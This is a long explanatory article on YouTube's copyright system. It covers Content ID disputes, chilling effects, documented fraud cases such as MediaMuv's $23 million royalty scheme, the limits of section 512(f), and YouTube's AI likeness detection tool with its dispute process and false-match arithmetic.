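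A label that sends a removal request can ask YouTube to act at once or after seven days. If it chooses the delay, the pianist can avoid the strike by cancelling her appeal or deleting the video within the week. On claims from the second half of 2022, YouTube counted 45,724 failed appeals, of which 13,841 ended in a removal. In the other 31,883 cases, about 70%, the uploader cancelled the appeal or the video was gone. Some of these uploaders must have realised they were wrong. Others may have had a good case and not dared to test it, but YouTube records both as failed appeals.

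One strike does limited damage. YouTube's *Copyright strike basics* explains that it expires after 90 days, provided that a first-time offender completes "Copyright School", a set of four multiple-choice questions. After three strikes, YouTube may close the account and any associated channels, remove all the videos and bar the owner from starting new channels. Members of its revenue-sharing programme get seven extra days to resolve the strikes, but they can't upload during that time. The danger grows with the number of disputes a channel has open. EFF describes creators with large back catalogues who receive a batch of new claims whenever Content ID changes, and who have to limit their disputes so that they can't collect three strikes within 90 days.

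After a removal, the pianist can send a counter-notice. Section 512 requires it to include an address, a sworn statement and consent to a federal court's jurisdiction. YouTube's *Submit a copyright counter notification* warns that the claimant will see the notice, so a critic may have to give her home address to the company she criticised. A lawyer can submit the notice for her, if she can afford one. YouTube also screens these notices, and it accepted fewer than a quarter of those that uploaders sent over removals from late 2022. Its examples of bad notices include one with no address and one from an uploader who thought that crediting the owner amounted to having permission.

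The label then has ten working days to show that it has taken legal action, or YouTube restores the video. Google requires a lawsuit to seek a court order against the uploader, not just damages. YouTube may also accept a complaint to the Copyright Claims Board, a small-claims tribunal. In 2025, 10,698 claims reached this stage, and fewer than 1% of them led to a lawsuit.

Few people seem willing to act on those odds. In an older post about Warner's claims on remix videos, EFF wrote that users with clear fair uses gave up even when it offered them free legal help. They feared statutory damages, which a court can award without proof of loss. EFF added that it knew of no copyright owner who had sued an individual YouTube user over a remix video.

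For someone who only disputes, the risk is small. If uploaders disputed about 0.5% of the 826 million claims from late 2022, they filed about 4.1 million disputes, and the 13,841 removals after failed appeals amount to about one per 300 disputes. Claimants can also request a removal straight after the first dispute, but YouTube calls that very rare. The rate is low partly because so many uploaders back down before a removal. The reward for disputing is often small too. If the pianist's video earns four dollars a year and her channel pays her rent, she could sensibly leave a claim alone even when she is certain it is wrong.

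### Evidence that people hold back

A chilling effect occurs when people withhold lawful speech or a valid objection for fear of the consequences. It is hard to measure because what people withhold leaves no record. Most of the larger studies are about formal copyright notices, which are more threatening than Content ID claims, and several rely on self-reports.

In *Privacy and Legal Automation*, Penney (2019) surveyed a nationally representative sample of more than 1,000 people and examined 500 Google blogs and 500 Twitter accounts targeted by notices. He concluded that notices may discourage a range of online activities, and that women and poorer people are probably more affected. He also found that telling people about their rights can reduce the effect. However, as Penney told Lumen, an archive of takedown notices, the survey presented hypothetical scenarios. People who imagine a legal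 threat may predict more or less caution than they would show.

The best evidence of actual behaviour comes from Twitter. Matias, Mou and colleagues (2023), in *Do Automated Legal Threats Reduce Freedom of Expression Online?*, tracked 9,818 accounts, with 5,171,111 tweets between them, before and after each received a notice from a copyright bot. On average, the accounts posted less after the notice, and their daily number of tweets went from rising to falling. This is much stronger evidence than a survey answer, but it doesn't show that people withheld lawful speech, since some may just have stopped posting pirated clips. Accounts may also be more likely to receive a notice when they are posting unusually often, so some of the decline might have happened anyway.

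Fan artists and writers are useful to survey because they often have a strong claim to fair use. *Copyright's Chilling Tale of Content Moderation* (Fiesler and Zacher, 2021) drew on a 2017 online survey of 2,376 people. *The Missing Stakeholder of DMCA 512* (Authors Alliance, 2020), which summarises the same survey, reports both improper takedowns and chilling effects. The Organization for Transformative Works, a group for fan creators, distributed the survey, so the respondents were probably more interested in copyright than most uploaders. The survey is therefore better evidence that improper takedowns and chilling effects occur than of how common they are.

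People may leave claims undisputed even when they don't fear losing their channels. Fiala's *Using Experimental Evidence to Design Optimal Notice and Takedown Process* describes a laboratory experiment that reproduced the familiar faults of notice and takedown, including too few complaints from people whose material providers had removed, even though participants had no channel to lose. However, the experimenters set the costs and rewards, so the result shows that ordinary incentives can keep people from complaining, not that they explain why few people dispute claims on YouTube.

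The evidence on Content ID itself has more detail but far fewer numbers. EFF's study rests on interviews with three creators and some of their colleagues. *YouTube's Copyright Filter Is Crushing Video Critique*, a Gizmodo article by the study's author, describes a year spent on interviews, YouTube's documentation and other people's reports. EFF campaigns against mandatory filters, and its interviewees all had hundreds of thousands of subscribers, so they had more to lose than typical uploaders, but also more help.

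Creators who spoke to EFF mostly described avoiding claims before there was anything to dispute. The video essayist Harry Brewis made a two-and-a-half-hour review of an animated series whose owner automatically blocks any match. He uploaded drafts and re-edited them until no clip ran longer than five seconds, which took an extra week and a half and cost $1,000 in legal fees. Other creators said they keep clips under seven seconds if they can, and choose shorter examples over better ones. When this works, Content ID makes no claim, so YouTube's figures don't show that the creator changed the video. The music reviewer Todd Nathanson gets a claim on every video and gives up the advertising money, because his income comes from fans who pay him directly. Since he contests none of the claims, YouTube's statistics don't distinguish his reviews from pirated songs.

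More recent interviews suggest that some creators accept claims as part of running a channel. *Decolonial Discourse in Postcolonial Contexts* (2026) reports that YouTubers made reaction videos despite expecting claims, because viewers wanted the videos and they brought in subscribers. The YouTubers also swapped advice on how to avoid claims, and often posted videos to Facebook, which they thought was less strict about copyright. Adapting in these ways also keeps the number of disputes down. Like EFF's study, the paper relies on creators' own accounts, and their theories about how YouTube enforces its rules may be wrong.

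Nobody seems to have asked a random sample of people who received Content ID claims why they didn't dispute them. Penney's finding about legal information suggests that some would object if they knew their rights, but knowing the law is not always enough. In January 2020, New York University's law school posted a panel discussion about how experts compare songs in copyright cases, and Content ID flagged the excerpts the panel played. The school's copyright specialists were sure the video was lawful, but they couldn't work out whether the school would lose its channel if they fought the claims to the end and failed. They decided not to dispute the claims until YouTube told them. YouTube never did, and the claims eventually disappeared without explanation.

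## Fraudulent claims and diverted revenue

A wrong claim pays whoever made it unless someone objects, and uploaders rarely do. Many of the wrong claims in the audit could have come from careless record-keeping. But people can also make false claims deliberately, and between 2016 and 2021 two men collected about $23 million this way for songs they didn't own.

### What a claim is worth

More than nine in ten Content ID claims redirect a video's advertising income to the claimant for as long as the claim stands. YouTube had paid out more than $9 billion this way by December 2022, and more than $12 billion by December 2024. Content ID made roughly four billion claims in those two years, so the additional $3 billion or so works out to about 75 cents per claim. This estimate is crude, because both totals are rounded and older claims continue to earn money. Few uploaders would spend an afternoon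 disputing a claim over 75 cents, but a company that can make millions of claims can profit from them.

While a dispute is open, advertisements keep running on the video, and YouTube holds the revenue and later pays it to whoever wins. If the uploader disputes within five days of the claim, YouTube holds everything the video has earned since the claim began. It holds only the revenue from the day of the dispute onward if the uploader waits longer.

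Suppose the pianist's Bach video earns $100 in its first month, $70 of it in the first ten days, and a label claims the video on the day she posts it. If she disputes the claim on the fourth day and wins, she gets all $100. If she waits until the eleventh day to dispute it and wins, she gets $30 and the label keeps $70. If she never disputes it, the label keeps the $100 and whatever the video earns after that.

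When a stranger falsely claims to own the song in a couple's wedding video, and the couple was never going to earn anything from the video, the musician who owns the song loses the revenue. Holding the money back doesn't help her, because she isn't a party to any dispute and may never hear of the claim.

A false claimant who loses an ordinary dispute gives up only the money that YouTube was holding and keeps the revenue received earlier. The larger risk for the claimant is that YouTube notices a pattern of false claims and withdraws access.

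### The MediaMuv fraud

The two men were Webster Batista Fernandez and Jose Teran. Batista described the scheme in his *Plea Agreement* with the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Arizona (2022), which refers to YouTube as "Y.T." In 2016 he noticed recorded songs online that nobody was monetising. He uploaded some of them to YouTube, said they were his and began to receive royalties. Early in 2017 he and Teran founded a company, MediaMuv, to do this in bulk.

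On 13 February 2017 Batista emailed YouTube under another person's name. He wrote that MediaMuv owned more than 50,000 songs, and asked for access to the content management system, which approved owners use to run Content ID. Once he and Teran had access, they hired helpers, between five and eight at one point, to build the catalogue. The helpers used a tool called Heartbeat to search YouTube for Latin music that was earning nothing. They downloaded each song and invented a record label for it, such as "J & C records", and Batista and Teran uploaded it as their own. Each helper got a share of the royalties from the songs they found.

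The files were real recordings, so the matches were presumably accurate, and only the owner's name was false. TorrentFreak's *U.S. Indicts Two Men for Running a $20 Million YouTube Content ID* (2021) quotes a complaint on Google's support forum that when people uploaded their own songs, MediaMuv claimed them. Better fingerprinting would not have helped these musicians, and might have let MediaMuv claim a few more videos.

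Picking songs that nobody was monetising was shrewd because Content ID can detect a conflict when two approved owners register the same recording, but not when a song has no registered owner. Many independent recordings went unclaimed in the audit, which suggests that a lot of music may still be open to whoever registers it first.

Accounts differ on how MediaMuv got access to Content ID. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Copyright ID Scammers Must Pay Artists $3.3m Restitution* states that the company was not a direct member and worked through a trusted intermediary. Batista's plea describes a contract with YouTube for the content management system and another with a rights administrator, "A.R.", which helped manage the songs. The plea is the better evidence, since Batista had to swear to it. A.R. did receive the royalties from YouTube and pay the two men. If it took a percentage, as such firms often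 do, it also earned more from a larger catalogue.

Somebody seems to have asked questions early on. In July 2017 one of the two men forged three contracts with companies that supposedly managed certain artists. To keep the operation going, the men sent these to YouTube and A.R., along with emails from employees who didn't exist. This apparently worked, although three contracts could have covered only a small part of a catalogue of 50,000 songs.

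The real owners' objections went to the people who were stealing from them. The *Government's Sentencing Memorandum* (2023) from the same U.S. Attorney's Office quotes Teran's reply to one objection, in which he said that MediaMuv had contracts and "we can keep discussing this in front of a federal judge". By then, people were openly discussing the fraud online. One forum thread about MediaMuv drew more than 150 replies, and New Times Broward-Palm Beach found a Twitter account that had named both men in January 2018 and posted 342 tweets about them and their circle over nearly four years.

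Criminal investigators from the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency, eventually built the case. Law enforcement officers interviewed Teran in October 2019, but a grand jury did not indict the pair until mid-November 2021, when YouTube was still paying MediaMuv. On 30 November, twelve days after Teran received his summons, another $285,344 arrived. He opened a new bank account the same day and moved $191,450 into it. He made his first court appearance the next day, after which YouTube stopped the payments.

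Batista put the scheme's total revenue at $23,464,450.35. That averages a little under $100 per song per year across 50,000 songs and nearly five years, an amount that an artist who had never earned anything from YouTube would not miss. Some artists lost far more, including one listed in the indictment whose music had earned the pair $132,702. Both men pleaded guilty. A federal judge sentenced Teran to 70 months in prison and Batista to 46, and ordered them to pay $3,365,352.85 in restitution, about 14% of the takings. The share is probably that low because most of the victims live outside the United States and many never filed a claim. TorrentFreak counted roughly 800 artists who had come forward.

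### Strikes for ransom, a false name and planted uploads

The other well-documented frauds used section 512 notices, which anyone can send. These frauds brought in much less money than MediaMuv did, or none, but their victims could lose their channels.

Christopher Brady, a Minecraft player from Nebraska, used copyright strikes to demand ransom from other players. According to YouTube's *Complaint for Violation of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act* (2019), he sent notices under false identities in January 2019 against two videos each from the Minecraft channels ObbyRaidz and Kenzo. He swore that he had made the videos and supplied links to other copies as proof. YouTube removed the videos and gave both channels strikes. Brady then wrote to ObbyRaidz, "We striked you", and threatened to file a third strike unless he received $150 by PayPal or $75 in bitcoin. He asked Kenzo for $300, or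 $200 in bitcoin. YouTube learned of the fraud only when the two creators made it public.

That summer Brady sent four notices against another player, known as Cxlvxn. Cxlvxn sent a counter-notice to get his videos back, which gave Brady his home address. Six days later someone made a hoax emergency call to send armed police to Cxlvxn's home. YouTube inferred from the timing that Brady was responsible, but the case settled before anyone had to prove it. Brady admitted to sending dozens of false notices, apologised, accepted an injunction and agreed to pay $25,000. YouTube planned to give the money to a nonprofit, according to an update to EFF's (2019) post on the case.

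Nicholas Minor posted music from the game Destiny 2 on YouTube, and its developer, Bungie, had some of it removed through an anti-piracy contractor. Minor thought the first notice was a mistake, because the video had been up for eight years, but he couldn't get an explanation from YouTube. He created Gmail accounts that imitated the contractor's and, in March 2022, after YouTube had closed his channel, began sending copyright notices in Bungie's name. He wanted revenge or, by his own account, publicity. He sent 96 notices, against fans' videos and Bungie's own channels, and many fans blamed Bungie. Bungie complained in its lawsuit that "any person, anywhere in the world" can send a notice on behalf of any rights holder.

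Bungie had trouble identifying who sent the notices. TorrentFreak's *Digital Trails* (2022) explains that a DMCA subpoena can identify an alleged infringer, but not the sender of a false notice. Google handed over its records after about three months, and they showed that the fake accounts shared an internet address with someone who had ordered a Destiny soundtrack for delivery to a house in California. Minor had also sent a false notice against his own channel and then answered it with a counter-notice that gave his real name.

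Pirate Monitor, a company registered in the British Virgin Islands, allegedly sent takedown notices against its own uploads to build a record that would help it get access to Content ID. YouTube had rejected its application and told it that access depended partly on showing a need and a history of proper takedown requests. In its counterclaims, YouTube (2020) alleged that the company's agents then opened more than a dozen accounts under other names, uploaded about 2,000 videos, including hundreds of clips from Hungarian films, and sent takedown notices against them. YouTube argued that Pirate Monitor must have lied either about having the right to upload the clips or about the clips being infringing.

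These are allegations by YouTube, which Pirate Monitor and the composer Maria Schneider were suing in a class action over access to Content ID. Pirate Monitor replied that YouTube's fraud claim lacked the specific facts that the law requires, though TorrentFreak's *YouTube Failed to Provide Evidence in Copyright Class Action Counterclaim* (2020) noted that it didn't deny the conduct. YouTube later cited an internet address that had been used for both uploads and notices. Complete Music Update reported that Pirate Monitor then dropped its own claims permanently and received no payment. Whether or not the allegations are true, an applicant can create a record of valid notices by uploading infringing copies and reporting them, which is a weakness if YouTube treats that record as evidence that the applicant is trustworthy.

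### Frequent abuse and expensive abuse

YouTube uses figures on abuse to justify restricting its stronger tools. In late 2022, its reviewers judged that over 5% of the videos targeted through the public webform were the subject of abusive removal requests, rising to over 6% a year later. For the Copyright Match Tool and the enterprise webform, the rate was 0.5% or lower. YouTube's list of common abusers includes impersonators, such as Minor, and "backdaters", who pretend to have made a video first, as Brady did. YouTube closes tens of thousands of accounts a year for attempted abuse.

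The abuse rates cover only the tools for requesting removals, and YouTube gives no such rate for Content ID. The rates also include only the abuse that reviewers recognised. MediaMuv's claims would have looked legitimate as long as YouTube believed the contracts.

A low rate of abuse can also do more damage than a high one if it applies to far more claims. Content ID accounted for 99.48% of copyright actions on YouTube in 2025, and all the other tools together accounted for about 13 million actions. If all of those had come through the webform and 6% had been abusive, there would have been about 785,000 abusive claims. Content ID would produce as many if just one in 3,200 of its claims were abusive. False Content ID claims are also easier to overlook than removals, since most just add advertisements.

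YouTube still has reason to limit access to Content ID, because Brady would have done much more harm with it than he did with a webform. But vetting applicants doesn't replace checking what they register, and MediaMuv passed the vetting with an email and a false name.

### Why section 512(f) rarely deters

Under section 512(f) of American copyright law, anyone who "knowingly materially misrepresents" that material is infringing, or that a host removed it by mistake, owes damages to the people harmed, including their legal fees. YouTube requires everyone who sends a notice through its webform to tick a box acknowledging this, and Brady did so each time.

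It is hard to prove that a sender knew a claim was false. In *Lenz v. Universal Music*, Stephanie Lenz posted a short video of her small son dancing to a Prince song, and Universal sent a notice against it. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held in 2016 that a copyright owner must consider fair use before sending a notice. But under the subjective good-faith test the court applied, an owner who does so and sincerely concludes that the use is unlawful is not liable, even if the conclusion is unreasonable.

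A person sending takedown notices may need to give fair use very little consideration to show good faith. EFF's *Court Rules Against Citizen Journalists in DMCA Takedown Case* describes a suit by the group Channel 781 over notices from the organisation WCAC. The man responsible for the notices had read about fair use, watched a short YouTube video on it, and separated the videos he thought might qualify from those he thought didn't. The court accepted this as good faith and wrote that section 512(f) does not require "a perfect or even reasonable fair use analysis". EFF, which plans to appeal, wanted the court to require a belief that was reasonable as well as sincere.

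The court's view has some merit, because fair use is hard to predict and a photographer who misjudges it without a lawyer shouldn't necessarily owe damages. But the test also protects people with strange beliefs about ownership. According to the *Underwood v Coallier Complaint* (2025), Julien Coallier registered a copyright in 2012 for what he called translations of Shakespeare's plays, and in 2024 sent YouTube notices against another man's videos of Shakespeare performances. If he honestly believed that his registration covered the videos, a claim under section 512(f) would probably fail.

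The law professor Eric Goldman, who has followed these cases for years, writes in Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Plaintiffs Make Some Progress in 512(f) Cases* (2024) that wins are "so rare that each one is noteworthy". Bungie won because Minor had confessed and didn't oppose the motion. The two sides then agreed on a judgment of $8.1 million, or $150,000 for each of 54 works, so the figure is weak evidence of what a court would award in a contested case. Some plaintiffs do win contested cases, including one who won at trial and again on appeal. Another plaintiff lost and had to pay the other side $91,000.

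Even a successful plaintiff may recover little. In a case that the law firm Finnegan describes, a federal court in California awarded the costs of the suit and of dealing with the notice, but nothing for damaged reputation, emotional distress or chilled speech. For a creator who lost a few days' advertising income, the provable loss may be smaller than the court's filing fee. Some proposals on digital replicas include fixed penalties, which would avoid this problem, but plaintiffs would still have to prove what the sender knew. The threat of perjury adds little, as Goldman writes in *Copyright Takedown Notices May Be Affecting Your Washing Machine Options* that nobody has ever been prosecuted for perjury for falsely declaring ownership in a notice.

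Some courts have begun to relax the test. In April 2024 a federal court in Illinois let a claim proceed on the theory of wilful blindness, under which a sender who avoids finding out the truth can count as knowing it. *It Takes a Lot for 512(f) Claims to Survive* (January 2026), from the same blog, describes a case about allegedly false counter-notices in which a claim survived an early attempt to dismiss it. The plaintiff had unusually good evidence, including an allegation that one defendant had demanded $9,000 from him when the counter-notices were submitted.

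Even a looser test under section 512(f) wouldn't cover most of YouTube's copyright system. The section applies to misrepresentations made under section 512, but a Content ID claim is made under a private agreement with YouTube, so the section probably doesn't apply until the claimant sends a removal request. MediaMuv could take money for years without sending one. Prosecutors instead charged its owners with wire fraud, money laundering and identity theft, which are criminal charges that uploaders can't bring themselves.

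## YouTube's likeness detection

Anyone who enrols in YouTube's likeness detection has to show a government ID and film their own face, so it would be difficult to register a stranger's face the way MediaMuv registered strangers' songs with Content ID. But the system still has to deal with lookalikes, genuine footage and people who object to lawful jokes, and a likeness claim can now block a video completely.

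### From a selfie to a removal request

The physician Mikhail Varshavski has more than 14 million YouTube subscribers as Doctor Mike. He first came across a deepfake of himself on TikTok, where it promoted a "miracle" supplement. According to CNBC's *YouTube’s new AI deepfake tracking tool is alarming experts and creators* (2025), he now uses YouTube's tool to review dozens of AI-manipulated videos a week.

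To enrol, a person agrees to YouTube's use of biometric technology, then submits an ID and a short selfie video. YouTube says the check can take up to five days. YouTube makes a face template from the selfie video and from pictures of the person's face in videos they have uploaded. It still calls the tool experimental and doesn't offer it in some countries.

YouTube searches each new upload once for the faces of enrolled people. It doesn't scan older videos (Rijo, 2026, *Likeness detection*), so a deepfake posted before its victim enrols won't turn up unless someone uploads it again. Possible matches go into a review queue, which the enrolled person can filter by a video's views or a channel's subscribers. For each match, they can ask YouTube to remove the video for violating their privacy, send a copyright removal request, or archive the match and leave the video up.

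The copyright option is useful because the queue can contain real footage. YouTube says the tool "may display videos featuring the actual faces of enrolled creators", such as short clips of their own videos on other people's channels. YouTube won't remove these clips under its privacy rules. Either the software is better at finding a face than at telling whether AI made it, or YouTube has set the test for AI loosely to miss fewer deepfakes. The tool still misses some, which YouTube tells people to report through its ordinary privacy complaint form.

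### How YouTube judges a request

YouTube decides likeness removal requests under its own privacy guidelines, which apply worldwide and can be stricter than local law. The person must be "uniquely identifiable", meaning other people could recognise them from the video. YouTube also considers whether the content is altered or synthetic, whether viewers are told so, how realistic it is, and whether it has value as parody, satire or a matter of public interest. Another factor is whether the content shows a public figure doing something sensitive, such as committing a crime or endorsing a product or a political candidate.

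The guidelines don't assign weights to these factors. Suppose a comedian posts a realistic AI video in which a senator endorses her own opponent. The satire is a reason to keep the video and the endorsement is a reason to remove it, so sensible reviewers could disagree. YouTube makes the final decision. This is better for the comedian than the Content ID dispute process, in which the claimant rules on its own claim, because the claimant here would be the senator.

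When YouTube opened the tool to politicians, it wrote in *Expanding likeness detection to civic leaders and journalists* that "detection does not guarantee removal". It promised to preserve parody and satire even when they criticise world leaders. YouTube may also give an uploader time to trim the video or blur a face before it reviews a complaint. Making the video private isn't enough, because the uploader could make it public again.

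### From a few celebrities to every adult

YouTube developed the tool with the talent agency CAA and tested it with top creators, including MrBeast and Marques Brownlee. In September 2025, YouTube announced that everyone in its revenue-sharing programme would get access (Axios, *YouTube expands likeness detection to all creators*, 2025). The first of them got it on 21 October, and MacRumors (2025) reported that all would have it by January 2026.

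A pilot group of government officials, political candidates and journalists followed on 10 March 2026. YouTube declined to say who was in it, even when journalists asked about President Trump, according to Axios' *YouTube expands deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists*. On 21 April YouTube opened the tool to entertainers and their agencies. Celebrities don't need a channel to use it, according to YouTube's *Expanding likeness detection to the entertainment industry* (2026). In May YouTube opened the tool to all creators aged 18 and over. Engadget's *YouTube's AI deepfake detection tool is now available to all creators* reported a spokesperson as saying that in practice anybody could use it. Content ID, by comparison, is still limited to owners YouTube has approved.

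At that point the tool matched only faces. The removal form included a question about whether a video also copied the person's voice, but a cloned voice over a slideshow would never have reached the queue. In September YouTube announced that it would add speaking voices later in the year. *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections* (Macdonald, 2026) describes this as an extra layer to make matches more accurate, and *YouTube adds tools and ramps up protection for creators* (RedShark News, 2026) gives the same purpose. If the voice only supplements the face, it could help distinguish the enrolled person from a lookalike, but the tool would still miss a cloned voice over a slideshow.

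YouTube began to roll out a separate tool for singing on 4 December 2026. Diab (2026) writes in *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music* that the tool scans YouTube for AI-generated content that simulates a participating artist's voice. The artist can then request removal or leave the content up. Tribute acts will probably be among the harder cases, because a human impressionist may sound very like the artist without using AI. The software therefore has to judge correctly both whose voice a recording resembles and whether AI generated it.

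### Likeness claims that block videos

On 19 August 2026 a YouTube employee announced on the company's help forum that the "Copyright" menu on each video's details page would become "Claims" and show Content ID claims and likeness claims together. In October 2025 YouTube had renamed the "Copyright" tab in its main menu "Content detection", according to its *Creator updates*.

The announcement changed how YouTube displays claims and how uploaders dispute them, but not the underlying policies. In *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos*, Rijo (2026) notes that the rules for both kinds of claim were already in YouTube's documentation, which includes the sentence "Likeness claims can block a video from being viewed completely." The claims can also apply to unlisted and private videos, so an advertising agency that uploads a draft for a client's approval could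 receive one before publishing it.

#### Who can file a claim

Content ID usually turns a match into a claim without anyone looking at the video, whereas a likeness claim starts with a complaint from the person depicted or an authorised representative. Requiring a complaint should catch many face-matching errors, because most people can tell whether they are looking at themselves. It protects parody much less, since someone who recognises herself in an unkind sketch may want it removed even if it is lawful.

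The representative who files a complaint may not know the person well. YouTube's privacy guidelines reject complaints from coworkers, employees and companies, with an exception for legal representatives. But on a channel with likeness detection, any manager, editor or limited editor can file on behalf of an enrolled owner or manager without further verification. A freelance video editor with one of these roles could therefore file a complaint, and YouTube would fill in the enrolled person's legal name on the form.

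Delegation makes sense for someone like Varshavski, who has dozens of videos to review each week. However, an assistant may not know that the star has licensed a replica to a sponsor, or may remove anything doubtful as a precaution.

YouTube plans to tell uploaders both who filed a claim and whose likeness it concerns. For ordinary privacy complaints, it promises not to give uploaders the complainant's name. The new arrangement is fairer to uploaders, who can't easily argue that someone is absent from a video if they don't know who that person is.

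#### Whether YouTube checks first

A YouTube employee probably checks a claim before the video is blocked, but YouTube hasn't made clear whether this happens every time. Its operations team reviews likeness removal requests and may see a screenshot from the selfie video for comparison. In its August announcement, quoted by Social Media Today, YouTube also wrote that a "valid claim" may lead to a block, which implies that a person or a system first assesses whether the claim is valid.

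Rijo reports that YouTube hasn't disclosed whether people review all disputes, how long a review takes or how many uploaders win. Creators already had doubts about YouTube's reviews, and in November 2025 some reported that YouTube had rejected their appeals within minutes.

#### The four grounds of dispute

An uploader can leave a likeness claim in place or dispute it on one of four grounds.

| Ground | What the uploader has to show | What is in dispute |
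|---|---|---|
| Explicit consent | The person gave documented, verified permission | Entitlement |
| Parody, satire or public interest | The use is transformative and serves comedy or criticism, or has a newsworthy context | Entitlement |
| Content not altered or made with AI | The recording is authentic and unedited, with no synthetic changes | Use of AI |
| Claimed content doesn't appear | The person's face or voice isn't in the video | The match |

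These grounds are sensible and cover a wrong match, a wrong judgement about AI and a lawful use, but some reasonable objections don't fit any of them. A documentary-maker who shortens a real interview and uses AI to remove traffic noise can't call the recording unedited, even though the result misleads nobody. Two friends who clone each other's voices for a sketch are unlikely to have signed anything. None of the grounds covers a crude cartoon of a real person that is neither funny nor newsworthy, although YouTube's guidelines treat realism as a factor in deciding the original complaint.

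According to Rijo, Google says uploaders who label a video as AI-generated still need the person's consent, although disclosure is one of the factors in the guidelines. Social Media Today expects that videos outside the four categories will probably stay restricted.

Under the privacy guidelines, YouTube makes the final decision on whether a violation occurred, so it presumably decides the disputes too. If so, it has to judge whether videos are satirical or newsworthy, which is at least as difficult as judging fair use, a question it leaves to claimants in Content ID disputes.

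#### No strike and no revenue share

Likeness claims don't lead to strikes. YouTube says that even a valid claim "will not negatively impact your channel's overall standing, health, or features". A creator with a good case can therefore dispute one without fear of losing her channel, which keeps some people from fighting copyright claims. However, in its privacy guidelines, YouTube tells uploaders not to upload another version featuring the same people after a removal, and warns that it suspends accounts that violate people's privacy.

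Claimants earn nothing from a successful likeness claim, so they can't use one to collect income as MediaMuv did from other people's songs. An impostor or a rival could still want a video gone, but would have to find another way to profit. A wrong likeness claim is usually worse for the uploader than a wrong Content ID claim, because a block removes the video's audience as well as its revenue.

The lack of payment may be temporary. YouTube told Axios in March 2026 that it was considering letting people monetise their likeness in videos that the tool finds. In December, Flynn reported in *YouTube cracks down on AI-generated music* (2026) that artists couldn't yet earn money from matches with their singing voices. Diab told her that control comes first and "may lead to future opportunities". Payment would also create an opportunity for fraud, because a false claim could earn money until someone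 disputed it.

An uploader who loses a dispute has few legal options. Section 512's counter-notice process and its penalty for false statements apply only to copyright removals. The article *YouTube’s AI ‘Likeness Detection’ Tool and the Emerging Law of Digital Identity* (2026) argues that section 230, an American law that protects platforms' good-faith moderation decisions, would shield YouTube from most suits. Uploaders generally can't sue a private company under the First Amendment either. The article also warns that the tool may discourage people from posting lawful videos, which is plausible, but nobody has measured it.

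### Few removal requests, and no figures

YouTube publishes exact counts of Content ID claims in its transparency reports, but for likeness detection it has published no figures for enrolled people, matches, removal requests, removals, blocks or errors. Amjad Hanif, who runs its creator products, told CNBC in December 2025 that early testing had been successful, but gave no measure of accuracy. eWeek's *YouTube Expands AI Likeness Detection to Celebrities* concluded in spring 2026 that the tool looked "more useful as an alert system than a complete answer" until YouTube shared more information.

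Hanif has said that creators request few removals. He told CNBC that the most common response by far was "I've looked at it, but I'm OK with it", and in March 2026 he told Axios that most of what creators found was "fairly benign or additive to their overall business". That is plausible for some creators, who may welcome a fan's AI clip as free publicity. Agents and rights advocates told CNBC that confusion and a lack of awareness were more likely reasons for the few requests, but neither side gave any numbers.

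Real footage in the queue could also partly explain why creators request so few removals. Suppose a creator's queue contains 1,000 videos, of which 900 are genuine clips of her show on fan channels and 100 are AI replicas. If she asks YouTube to remove 60 of the replicas, her requests cover only 6% of the matches but 60% of the replicas. A low rate of requests per match can therefore be misleading about how often creators act against replicas. To work out that rate, we would need to know how many matches contain AI.

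Hanif also made his remarks before YouTube opened likeness detection to all adults. The first users were professional creators, many with an interest in being seen as widely as possible. A teacher who enrols because a pupil has made a cruel video of her will probably respond differently.

### Lookalikes and the number of templates

As more people enrol, a stranger's face has more chances to match somebody's template by mistake. Let *p* be the chance of a false match between that face and one template, and *N* the number of templates. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of no false matches is (1 − *p*)^*N*, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

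YouTube hasn't published *p*, so the two values below are invented.

| Enrolled templates | False match if *p* is one in a million | False match if *p* is one in ten million |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 4,000,000 | 98% | 33% |

Even the worse of the two detectors seems fine with 3,000 templates, roughly the size of a celebrity pilot, but with a million it finds a false match for most faces. The last row uses 4 million, the number of partner creators who were eligible before the tool opened to all adults, according to MediaPost's *YouTube Rolls Out Likeness Detection To All Creators Over 18*. Far fewer may have enrolled.

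Enrolled people might not notice the change. Suppose a million videos a day each show one stranger's face, and *p* is one in a million. Each enrolled person then gets about one false match a day, whether 3,000 people have enrolled or a million. But the chance that any given uploader ends up in somebody's queue rises two-hundredfold as enrollment grows from 3,000 to a million. YouTube could therefore receive no more complaints per enrolled person despite the greater risk to uploaders.

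The table overstates the harm, and perhaps the number of matches too. The software also checks for signs of AI, which should keep many ordinary videos out of the queue, and most people who see a stranger there will archive the match. The comparisons also aren't independent, because errors concentrate on people who resemble someone enrolled. An identical twin might match every time, while most faces match nobody. Still, YouTube would need a much lower *p* for a database of millions than for its first pilot, or another way to remove the extra matches.

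Lookalikes can dispute a claim on the fourth ground, that the person doesn't appear, but this is harder when the lookalike has used AI on herself. In May 2026 YouTube introduced avatars for Shorts, which it generates from a creator's own face and voice. Suppose a woman who resembles an enrolled actress posts a Short with her own avatar, and the actress's assistant files a claim. The woman can't argue that the video was made without AI, so she has to persuade YouTube that the face is her own. Her ID would help, but Rijo notes that the video's automatic label and watermark wouldn't protect her from the claim.

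Shared names cause less trouble because the system matches faces, so two people called John Smith can both enrol. However, the name on a person's ID must match the name on their Google payments profile. If a team shares one account, it may be tied to the first member who verified, which blocks everyone else. YouTube tells such teams to add each member as a manager with their own account. When several people have enrolled through one channel, YouTube shows their full legal names beside their matches, so a performer who uses a stage name may reveal her legal name to every editor.

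Meta began testing face matching before YouTube did, as Rijo points out, and used it for a narrower purpose. The test, announced in October 2024, targeted scam advertisements that use pictures of celebrities. Meta's software compares the face in an advertisement with the celebrity's profile pictures only after flagging the advertisement as a possible scam. If they match and Meta confirms the scam, it blocks the advertisement. Because this process excludes most innocent pictures, a larger share of matches should be correct than if Meta scanned everything. It also works on scams that use a genuine photograph. But the celebrity doesn't get a queue of matches to review, and the system wouldn't find a deepfake in an ordinary video.

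### The faces of people who never enrolled

YouTube has to scan everyone's face, including children's, to find the enrolled ones. It says it discards the data immediately when a face doesn't match, and that it can't identify anyone who hasn't signed up. On that basis, it denies performing facial recognition on everyone in its videos.

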